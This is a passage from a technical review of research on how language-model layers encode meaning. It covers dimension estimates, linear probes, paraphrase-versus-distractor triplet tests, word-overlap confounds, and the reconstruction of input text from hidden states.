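Their estimate uses distances between neighbours. In a space of d dimensions with points spread evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d. If r_k is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, then reaching twice as many neighbours requires a distance of about

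r_2k = 2^(1/d) · r_k

To enclose twice as many evenly spread neighbors, the distance from a point has to double on a line but grow by only about 7% in ten dimensions. The most likely dimension, d, can therefore be estimated from the distance ratios observed at many points.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to 20-token passages from three text collections, using the last token's hidden state to represent each passage. They tested five models of 32 layers each: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states was only in the tens. In four of the models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20, while in OPT it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the end.

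Two controls link the phase to language processing. When the researchers shuffled the words in the texts, which preserved word frequencies but destroyed the sentences, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, whose developers published versions from different points in training, the peak was absent before training and grew during it. So neither the architecture nor the vocabulary of the texts is enough to produce the peak.

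To find out what the high-dimensional layers contain, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer. Around the start of the high-dimensional phase, sentence length began to get harder to recover. Three other tasks were to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether a replaced word made the sentence incoherent, and whether two clauses were in a plausible order. Accuracy on these peaked or nearly peaked during the phase. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting toxic comments also levelled off there. OPT is the most telling comparison because its phase comes late and its accuracy levels off late too.

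Once accuracy levelled off, it mostly stayed level through the last layer rather than declining. This suggests that the information first becomes available in the middle layers and that later layers keep it. Models that reached the phase earlier also tended to predict text better (ρ = 0.65 between the starting layer and the model's average next-token surprisal), but this correlation is only suggestive because it comes from 15 combinations of five models and three collections.

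The same layers can have low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension because the two studies measure different kinds of spread. Prompt entropy measures spread among the tokens within one text, while intrinsic dimension is measured across many texts, each represented by one vector. A layer can make the token embeddings within each text more alike while the texts differ from one another in more ways.

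### Linear probes and their controls

Unlike a cosine, a linear probe learns from examples which directions matter. To predict a rating y, such as how pleasant people find a word, from the word's embedding e, it uses

ŷ = w · e + b

and chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the errors on the training words small. Ridge regression, a common version, adds a penalty for large weights. Researchers then test the probe on words it was not trained on and compute

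R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the mean ȳ, and negative for one that does worse.

Researchers prefer simple probes because a sufficiently powerful one could compute the answer from other information in the vector. Its success would then show that the information is recoverable at that layer, but not that it is easy to read. Even a linear probe is fairly powerful in a large model. With 3,200 training words and 5,120 dimensions, it has more weights than examples, so without the penalty it could fit almost any list of ratings, including a random one. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they shuffle the ratings among the words and train the probe again. The probe's selectivity is its original result minus its result on the control task.

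Tikhomirova and Wulff used this design for their 58 measures, drawing 4,000 words at random for each of ten repetitions. They tested five encoders like BERT and five decoders of 14 to 32 billion parameters. Selectivity did not peak in the final layer for any combination of model and measure. The last fifth of the layers contained under 1% of the peaks in the decoders and 7% in the encoders.

The encoder figure depends on whether the R² for shuffled ratings is subtracted. With plain R², the last fifth of layers contained 30% of the encoders' peaks, while the decoders' share remained under 1%. The shuffled ratings gave R² values between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting them raises the score. For example, a layer with an R² of 0.45 for the real ratings and −0.05 for the shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.50. A layer with 0.40 and −0.30 has a selectivity of 0.70, although it predicts the real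 ratings less accurately. The evidence against the last layer is therefore strong for decoders but weaker for encoders.

The peaks were also broad. When the words appeared in context, large parts of the network kept 80% to 90% of the best selectivity. In the last fifth of the decoders' layers, selectivity was on average only 0.07 below the best. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that the information is still present in these late layers but harder to reach.

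The order in which the measures peak is more informative than any single peak. Word frequency was most readable in early layers, and concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning in later ones. To compare whole curves, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed each measure's center of mass, which is the average relative depth of the layers, weighted by how far each layer's selectivity exceeds that of the least selective layer. With embeddings averaged over 50 sentences, the order of these centers correlated at more than 0.30 for every pair of models, and at more than 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. The agreement persisted without the measures derived from text statistics, such as frequency.

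Probes may also detect a concept from the words alone, without using context. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B to detect concepts such as ambition in a text. The researchers expected probes on the input embeddings to fail, since no layer has yet combined the words, but accuracy was already 87% with the embeddings averaged over the text. Shuffling the labels cannot expose this problem, because it breaks their link to the vocabulary as well as to the meaning. The useful baseline is accuracy at depth zero, the input embeddings, and only gains over it in later layers are evidence that those layers have built up the concept from context.

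### Relations that cosine misses

Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" are hard to distinguish in embeddings because they occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors tend to be close. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether probes can separate such pairs. They drew 1,000 pairs from the lexical database WordNet for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (from "dog" to the more general "animal") and hyponyms (from "dog" to "beagle"). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". A linear classifier then predicted the relation from the average of the sentence's hidden states. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the classifier could not rely on memorized words.

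Guessing among the five classes would be right 20% of the time. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

In the middle layers, cosines between the words were nearly the same, and close to 1, among synonyms, among antonyms and between the two groups. In Llama, a slight difference reappeared at the last layer. A researcher relying on cosine would have concluded that the middle layers do not distinguish antonyms from synonyms, but in Llama a probe can tell them apart almost perfectly.

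This contrast is somewhat overstated. Diera and Scherp computed the cosines from the words without the sentences, so the two methods had different inputs. Anisotropy also produces near-identical cosines, and centering or standardizing the vectors might have restored some of the difference. For hypernyms and hyponyms, however, no correction could help, because the cosine of "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order and so cannot show which word is more general. Probes can use the order of the words in the sentence, though not reliably. When Diera and Scherp reversed the pairs and swapped the correct labels accordingly, accuracy fell by 0.24 to 0.29 for hyponyms and by 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernyms.

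The study's evidence about depth is weaker than it first appears. Its centers of mass were close to 0.5 for every relation and model, which Diera and Scherp take to mean that most of the signal is in the middle layers. But they weighted each layer by its full accuracy, so a flat curve would also have its center at 0.5. If a 32-layer model had an accuracy of 0.88 in the first 24 layers and 0.98 in the last eight, its center of mass would be 0.51 by this formula, but 0.89 by Tikhomirova and Wulff's, which counts only the accuracy above the worst layer. The confidence intervals for the peak layers were also broad, and Diera and Scherp accept that no relation has a layer specific to it.

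The layers differed more when the wording changed. Llama's accuracy averaged over layers fell by 25 points when the pair appeared in an unfamiliar sentence and by 17 points when it appeared without a sentence, but accuracy at the best layer fell much less. Many layers must therefore encode the relation in a way that depends on the sentence used in training.

### Paraphrases and translations

The tests so far mostly concern words or broad categories of text. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 short English sentences, each with a paraphrase, translations into six languages, and a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, a twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox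 hid behind a bush".

Their similarity score measures how similarly originals and paraphrases are arranged, so it can be high even if sentences aren't close to their own paraphrases. For each original, they found its nearest neighbour among the other originals and ranked how near the two corresponding paraphrases were, relative to the other paraphrases. They repeated this starting from the paraphrases and combined the ranks into a score that is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

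Pairs of paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Pairs of syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers concatenated the last few tokens' vectors. Grammatical form is therefore present throughout, while shared meaning emerges only after the early layers.

The researchers then tried to remove the meaning. They averaged the vectors of a sentence's six translations into a centroid T, which should keep what the translations share and blur what is particular to each language. From the English sentence's vector X they subtracted the part that points along T:

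X − (X · T / ‖T‖²) T

Subtracting a sentence's own centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Subtracting the centroid of an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect, so the drop was not just the result of removing an arbitrary direction. The similarity between syntax twins hardly changed. In a retrieval test, the correct paraphrase was among the three closest candidates 85% of the time at the best layer before the subtraction. This fell to 66% after subtracting the sentence's own centroid, but only to 83% after subtracting that of another sentence.

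This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring semantic content as defined by what differently worded texts share, and it locates that content in the central layers without training a probe. However, translations share a topic as well as an exact meaning, and the test had no distractors to separate the two. Together, the centroids for meaning and syntax accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length. The smaller Qwen2-7B behaved much like DeepSeek-V3, but in Gemma 3 12B the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped. Acevedo and colleagues did not apply the subtraction while the model was generating text, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the content that can be read from these layers.

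Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found a similar change with depth by comparing models. They used representational similarity analysis on 16 models, giving one model in each pair the original sentences and the other an altered version. In the first layer, sentences with scrambled words matched the originals better than paraphrases did, which suggests that this layer mainly represents which words are present. The order reversed in deeper layers. In the next-to-last layer, the correlation was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases and 0.22 for scrambled sentences.

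Even deep layers may not capture every aspect of a sentence's meaning in this kind of comparison. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" barely changed the correlation. Changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", and making similar changes to other sentences, reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. This gap was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network.

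### Word senses in Llama 2

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) make the clearest case for lower layers in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*. They tested a 32-layer Llama 2 on Word in Context, a dataset that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. At each layer, they computed the cosine between the word's two standardized hidden states and answered "same" if it exceeded a threshold set on separate examples. Random guessing scores 50%, and people score about 80%.

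Hidden states taken directly from the target word were most accurate at layer 11, at 63.6%. Some of the errors were unavoidable because a decoder cannot use the words that come later, and 19% of the target verbs in the test data began the sentence, so they had no earlier context to indicate their sense. When Liu and colleagues repeated the sentence and used the word's second occurrence, accuracy rose to 68.1% and the best layer shifted from 11 to 8. BERT-large, tested the same way on the unrepeated sentence, reached 71.0% at layer 22 of 24.

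Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model has to predict. BERT is trained to restore a missing word at its own position, so the word's meaning stays relevant there through the last layer. Llama 2 has to predict the next word, so its later layers use each position to represent what comes next. To support this explanation, they took the hidden state from the token just before the target word in the repeated sentence, where the model is preparing to predict the target, and found that accuracy kept rising with depth. Llama 2's best result, 72.7% at layer 21, came from a prompt asking what the word means "in one word", with the vector taken from the final colon.

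The late layers of Llama 2 therefore do contain information about word senses, but more of it at the position from which the model is about to produce the word or its meaning than at the word itself. Liu and colleagues' summary, roughly that lower layers encode word meaning and higher layers make predictions, is true of the target word's own position but not of the network as a whole.

### How the kind of meaning moves the peak

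Information that the word itself supplies, such as its frequency, becomes easiest to read at the earliest depth. The sense of an ambiguous word depends on some context, and in Llama 2 it is easiest to read at the word's position, about a quarter to a third of the way up through the layers. The meaning that a sentence shares with its paraphrases depends on combining more words, and it is easiest to read in the central layers.

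*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) shows a similar difference within one model and method. The study trained probes on Llama 3 8B to recover how the entities described in a text are related. Overall, the probes worked best on the middle layers. For family trees, however, the type of relation was already fairly readable in shallow layers, probably because first names reveal gender. For metro maps, readability peaked in later layers, because station names don't show how the stations are connected.

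The table below gives relative depths, from 0 at the input to 1 at the last layer. They are only partly comparable, because the studies extracted embeddings in different ways and tested different kinds of meaning. If a study used several extraction methods, the table lists them separately where the depths are known.

| Study | Models | Test | Extraction | Depth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | 32 embedding tasks | One vector per text from each layer's output | Often around 0.5 |
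| Cheng and colleagues | Five 32-layer decoders | Classifiers for word order and coherence | Last token | Levels off between about 0.2 and 0.6 (OPT: 0.5 to 0.7) |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | Five encoders, five decoders | Linear probes for 58 word measures | Word alone, in a fixed question, or averaged over 50 sentences | Varies by measure; never the last layer (selectivity) |
| Diera and Scherp | Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probes for word relations | Mean over a sentence containing both words | Broad and unstable |
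| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Shared neighbourhoods of paraphrases | Last three tokens, joined or averaged | Central layers, with a clear fall only at the last |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 | Same or different word sense | Word itself | 0.34 |
| | Llama 2 | Same | Word in a repeated sentence | 0.25 |
| | Llama 2 | Same | Final colon of a prompt | 0.66 |
| | BERT-large | Same | Word itself | 0.92 |
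| Schiekiera and colleagues | Eight decoders | Match with the model's own word choices | Word in a fixed prompt | About 0.30 |
| | Eight decoders | Same | Word averaged over 50 sentences | About 0.72 |

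## How often does a layer place a different meaning closer than a paraphrase?

A layer can sort texts well by topic but still fail when two texts share most of their words and differ in meaning. The paraphrase test is designed to catch these failures. The failure rate depends on the model and the layer's depth, and to a large extent on how the test sentences differ from one another.

### The triplet test

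The paraphrase test uses triplets of a text (the anchor), its paraphrase and a similarly worded distractor. Rizwan and colleagues give this example from a dataset called SugarCrepe++:

- Anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

They scale every layer embedding to length 1 and measure the straight-line distance d_ℓ between two texts at layer ℓ. This ranks pairs exactly as cosine does, because d² = 2 − 2 cos. A triplet is a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. For N triplets of an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a distractor x, the success rate is

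SR_ℓ = (1/N) Σ 1[d_ℓ(a, p) < min(d_ℓ(a, x), d_ℓ(p, x))]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The order-inversion rate is the share of triplets that fail, 1 − SR_ℓ.

Suppose the motorcycle triplet had these invented distances at three layers of a model:

| Layer | Anchor–paraphrase | Anchor–distractor | Paraphrase–distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.62 | Inversion |
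| 15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Inversion |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Success |

At layer 5, the anchor is closer to the distractor than to its paraphrase. At layer 15, the anchor is closer to its paraphrase, but the paraphrase is closer to the distractor than to the anchor, so the formula still counts an inversion. The paper's definition in words mentions only the anchor's two distances, so by that definition layer 15 would not count as an inversion.

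The two definitions have different chance rates. If a layer had no relevant information, the three distances would come in random order, and the anchor–paraphrase distance would be the smallest in a third of triplets. The order-inversion rate would then be 67% under the formula and 50% under the looser definition. A rate of 60% is therefore better than chance under the formula but worse than chance under the looser definition.

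### Word overlap misleads at every depth

Rizwan and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They also tested two models trained to produce embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model built on Gemma 3.

Their first dataset was CounterFact, which consists of unfinished statements about named entities. One anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". They sampled 5,000 anchors and kept the five most similarly worded distractors for each, which gave 25 triplets per anchor and 125,000 in all. Triplets with the same anchor are not independent, so confidence intervals must account for this. The 4,752 items from SugarCrepe++ are image captions. Their distractors replace an object, attribute or relation, or swap two objects or two attributes.

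In the base and instruction-tuned models, inversions occurred throughout the network, but less often in the upper layers. The two versions of a model performed similarly up to about mid-depth, after which the instruction-tuned version improved faster. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where a changed name usually identifies the distractor. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object changed and poorly when an attribute or relation changed, such as "inside" and "outside".

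*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a similar effect for single words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The same word used in two different senses had more similar representations than two synonyms did, and this held across layers.

Mean pooling generally produced fewer inversions than the last token, most clearly on CounterFact. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a single token holds too little of the sentence's context. The final word may also affect the last-token results. CounterFact statements stop before the answer, so in the example above the anchor and the distractor both end in "from" while the paraphrase ends in "to". Many SugarCrepe++ captions end in a full stop regardless of their meaning, which could explain why the gap between the pooling methods is smaller there.

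Word overlap also affected tools built on these representations. For 500 documents, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a text that reused the document's words but was about something else. BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing token vectors, scored this text at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

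In another experiment, they edited 2,000 facts in Llama 3 8B by changing its weights, then tested prompts about other facts. The model's top prediction changed on 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited one and on 49.3% of those worded differently. Word overlap therefore had some effect on the output as well as on the distances, but most of the unwanted changes happened without it.

### The dip at mid-depth

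With mean pooling, the success rate dips around the middle of the network and then recovers, while with the last token it stays flat or rises slowly over the same layers. Rizwan and colleagues made two further measurements to find out what happens in these layers.

One was a probe for token identity. It applies a linear map to the hidden state at each position and finds the token whose input embedding is most similar to the result. Its accuracy was high in the earliest layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered later, and fell again near the end.

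The other was performance on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, weakened at about 40% to 60% depth and recovered near the top. Reranking scores were flat, and clustering scores rose unevenly. The best scores were mostly in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. The size of the dip is hard to judge because the paper sometimes describes benchmark performance at 40% to 60% depth as degraded and sometimes as nearly constant.

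Word overlap misleads most where the words are hardest to identify, which is possible because comparing distances does not require identifying any words. An anchor and a distractor made of nearly the same tokens go through nearly the same computation, so their vectors can stay close together even at a depth where a linear probe can no longer identify the tokens. A penalty also limits how much the probe's map changes the hidden state, so low accuracy mainly shows that the hidden state no longer resembles the token's input embedding. The token may still be recoverable by other means.

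### Are compressed layers the best or the worst?

Skean and colleagues concluded that the compressed middle layers often produce the best embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues measured the same kind of compression, low prompt entropy, but found weak embeddings where it was strongest and just after. They concluded that good embeddings emerge later, as the representations spread out again. Neither group found the last layer best, so they disagree about the layers around 40% to 60% depth.

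The choice of tasks explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. The dip appeared in classification and sentence-similarity tasks, and the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues used include all three of Rizwan and colleagues' classification tasks and three of their four sentence-similarity tasks. However, ten of the 32 involve clustering or reranking, which showed no dip, so an average over all 32 could hide part of the dip.

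Differences between models are a more promising explanation. Size alone can't be the reason. Much of the layer analysis by Skean and colleagues used small models such as Pythia-410M, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 32 tasks on larger decoders and found that performance peaked between 25% and 75% depth, 10% to 20% above the early and late layers. That range is wide enough to include the dip and good layers on both sides of it. Model family may matter more than size. Three of the six models that Rizwan and colleagues tested derive from Gemma 3 12B, and Acevedo and colleagues found that similarity between paraphrases dipped in that model after an early rise, unlike in DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2-7B. But Gemma 3 can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues describe the dip as common to the model families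 they tested.

Extreme tokens can lower prompt entropy on their own, which also weakens the compression account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the drop to the first token. When they stopped the first MLP in Llama 3 8B from adding its output to that token, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The entropy curve is therefore poor evidence that a text's content is compressed, and poor evidence for either side about what compression does to embeddings. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still credit compression with the good mid-depth scores, but for this intervention they report entropy, attention and vector length, not embedding quality.

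The same token may also contribute to the dip, because the mean-pooling formula that Rizwan and colleagues give includes every token. Once that token dominates the means, the small differences between texts depend partly on how many tokens each text has. A distractor usually matches the anchor in length, while a paraphrase often doesn't, and that difference could cause inversions. This explanation partly fits the depth at which the success rate recovers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the other tokens' vectors start to grow at about 40% to 60% depth, which would weaken the distortion in roughly the same layers.

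Pooling cannot explain every dip, though. The token-identity probe reads one position at a time and its results still dip, as do those of a word-sense probe that Rizwan and colleagues ran on Gemma 3 12B. Repeating the triplet test without the first token would show how much of the dip in the success rate comes from pooling.

### Distractors are smaller edits than paraphrases

Reversing a statement usually takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of its words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) argues that this difference has distorted many tests of negation. The audit measures edit size by Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. In its corpora, natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases about 0.06. The motorcycle triplet has the same imbalance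 when overlap is counted in words. The distractor and the anchor share 6 of their 8 distinct words (0.75), while the paraphrase and the anchor share 3 of 9 (0.33).

An inversion on this triplet could mean that the layer does not distinguish "inside" from "outside", or that it does but rewriting the whole sentence moves the vector further than changing one word. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) faced a similar ambiguity in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They found that antonyms and negations changed last-layer vectors less than expected, and suspected that the high word overlap was responsible.

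Frias separates the two explanations with a matched design, which gives every anchor four variants:

| | Wording close to the anchor | Wording far from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Light rephrasing | Full paraphrase |
| Opposite meaning | Small reversal | Reversal in new words |

The usual test compares a small edit that reverses the meaning with a full paraphrase, so meaning and edit size change together. The matched test compares the two meanings within each column, where overlap with the anchor is about equal.

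The score is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposite-meaning pair. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for chance and 0 if every opposite-meaning pair has a higher cosine than every same-meaning pair. Frias tested nine configurations of sentence encoders on two tasks. In the usual comparison, AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.04 in the rest. In the matched comparison, the same encoders scored between 0.440 and 0.815. Some were still at chance, but none still placed nearly all opposite-meaning pairs closer than same-meaning pairs.

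The unmatched result still matters in practice, because real texts have the same imbalance. One deployed safety check that Frias examined approved all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The audit is limited evidence about representations, because it has only 10 pairs per cell, labels from one annotator, and results for the encoders' final embeddings but not for individual layers.

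Rizwan and colleagues used triplets similar to those in the usual comparison, so their order-inversion rates can't show how much meaning a layer represents. The changes in these rates across layers are better evidence, since every layer received the same triplets. But fewer inversions in the upper layers could mean either that meaning affects the distances more there or that the number of changed words affects them less.

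### Matching word overlap at each layer

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) controlled for word overlap in a larger test at several depths. It used sentence pairs from PAWS-X, where both paraphrases and non-paraphrases share most of their words, and balanced the overlap between the two groups. When models read the sentences separately, the cosine between their last-token states separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.63 across 20 models. The AUC stayed near chance at all the depths shown, without falling clearly below it, and had no strong peak or dip in the middle layers.

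The middle layers did much better when the model processed both sentences as one text. A linear probe on the last token reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It worked best at layer 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one reduced the AUC to chance, so the probe was not responding only to the format or to one of the sentences.

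Mid-depth layers can therefore hold the result of comparing two meanings even when the distance between separate embeddings hardly reflects the difference. For these sentences, the separate hidden states also contain some of the information needed to detect the difference, but it is harder to extract. Deng trained a small attention network on all the tokens of both sentences, and it reached 0.68 to 0.87. That took 49,000 training pairs, while the probe on the joint text needed about 1,200.

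### Scores that point the wrong way

An AUC near 0 means that a score separates the two groups but gives the higher values to the wrong one, which is called a sign inversion. The information is still present, since reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of 0.04 into 0.96, whereas an AUC of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The encoders in the unmatched negation test showed a sign inversion because their cosines were higher for smaller edits, and the negations were smaller edits than the paraphrases.

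A direction in the hidden states can in principle be inverted too. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report such a case in Llama-3.2-1B at 60% depth. They used 50 questions to find a direction that marks correct answers, then scored each candidate answer by the dot product of its hidden state with that direction. They built the direction in two ways, with h for the last token's normalized hidden state:

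- standard: the average of h(question, correct answer) − h(question, no answer)
- contrastive: the average of h(question, correct answer) − the mean of h(question, wrong answer) over the wrong answers

On four-option science questions, choosing the candidate with the highest standard score gave the right answer 26.1% of the time, compared with 35.0% when choosing by the model's own probabilities. The paper describes the standard direction as negatively correlated with correctness at this depth.

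Its more detailed results do not support that description. If the direction were inverted, the lowest-scoring candidate would be correct more often than the highest-scoring one. On 500 test questions, the highest-scoring candidate was correct 29.4% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 20.8%, with chance at about 25%. The standard direction therefore favored correct answers, but only weakly. For the contrastive direction, the figures were 44.2% and 11.2%.

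Armstrong and colleagues convincingly explain the weakness. The standard direction mostly encodes that the question has an answer, which is common to all four candidates. Subtracting the wrong answers removes this shared component, much as matching word overlap removes the effect of edit size.

At 75% depth, the paper lists the contrastive direction's highest-scoring candidate as correct 53.2% of the time and its lowest-scoring candidate as correct 54.0% of the time. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because, barring ties, the same answer cannot score both highest and lowest, so the two cannot add up to more than 100%. Because of this error, the paper's claim that the two directions nearly coincide at that layer of Llama also needs rechecking.

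## How much of the text can be rebuilt from a layer, and what does that locate?

Distances and linear probes test whether a layer makes some part of the meaning easy to read. Text inversion tries to rebuild the whole input text from one layer's hidden states. If someone can rebuild the text word for word, they can also recover its meaning from that layer, so inversion looks like a direct way to find where content is kept. Much of the research comes from computer security, because some systems run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only the hidden states to a server, on the assumption that nobody can turn them back into text.

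### Scoring a rebuilt text

The strictest score is exact match, the share of texts rebuilt with every token correct. Token overlap gives partial credit and ignores word order. If the original has n tokens, the rebuilt text has m, and c of them match, then

F1 = 2c / (n + m)

A third group of scores estimates semantic similarity, using BERTScore, the cosine between embeddings of the two texts, or a rating from another language model.

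Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, give the example of "is the second era of the Hade", a passage cut off after eight tokens, which their method rebuilt as "is the third era of the Hade". The rebuilt text fails exact match, but six of the seven words agree, so the F1 over words is 12/14, or 0.86. BERTScore is 0.99, even though the text now refers to a different era. As with order inversions, shared wording can produce a high semantic score when the meaning differs, so a high score is weaker evidence than it seems that the rebuilt text kept the original meaning.

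### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a whole decoder-only model is almost surely injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Many researchers had assumed that transformers lose part of their input, because attention and normalization can each turn different vectors into the same one.

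Write r(s; θ) for the last token's hidden state after the last layer, given a text s and weights θ. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common GELU activation has and the older ReLU lacks. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

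s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. For almost every draw, no two different texts within the length limit share a last state. Exceptions can be built, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, but the chance of drawing such weights is zero, just as the chance of drawing exactly 0.5 from the numbers between 0 and 1 is zero.

The proof starts with two fixed texts and the squared distance between their last states, as a function of the weights:

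D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Because the components are real-analytic, so is D. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial that isn't constantly zero has only finitely many roots. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two texts is enough to show that almost all settings do. If the texts differ in the last token, we can switch off the layers' contributions and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch. Because there are finitely many pairs of texts, the weights that make any pair collide still have no volume in total. A gradient step cannot turn a region that has volume into a set that has none, so training does not produce collisions either.

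The result also holds for earlier layers. If two texts had identical states at every position of some layer, the remaining layers would compute the same last state for both, which the theorem rules out. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats the last token's state at each layer separately and reaches the same conclusion, which holds unless some pair of texts produces the same state under every possible setting of the weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities.

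The theorem doesn't establish how far apart two states are, and it doesn't strictly cover most real models. Von Strauss notes that the proof excludes clipped gradients and low-precision training, both of which are common. For actual models, the evidence comes from a search for collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. The sample is a tiny part of all possible texts, but it gives no evidence that trained models behave differently from the idealized ones.

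### Recovering tokens one at a time

The same paper turns the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT. In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Someone who has the model's weights and one layer's states at every position can therefore try candidate first tokens, keep the one that reproduces the observed state, and repeat this for each later token. This takes at most T × |V| trials for T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|. Trying promising candidates first greatly reduces the work. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SIPIT tried under 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

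SIPIT rebuilt all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds for trying candidates in random order. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not depend on the text making sense. It also made no errors on Mistral and Llama models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

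Other inverters (procedures that rebuild text from hidden states) do less well with the same material. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer. For 10-token texts, exact match rose from about 14% with 250 search steps per token to 84% with 2,000, and to 97.5% when the search also checked more candidates at the end. The model and the layer stayed the same, so the improvement came from the search. Most errors involved "the", "and", "of" and commas, whose embeddings lie close to those of other tokens, while the search recovered names and digits almost perfectly. A rebuilt text that fails exact match may therefore have lost very little of its meaning.

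### Rebuilding a text from one vector

SIPIT needs a state for every position and recovers only one new token from each, so its success does not show that any single vector holds the text in a usable form. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the whole input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of efficiently recovering the text from that vector to future work.

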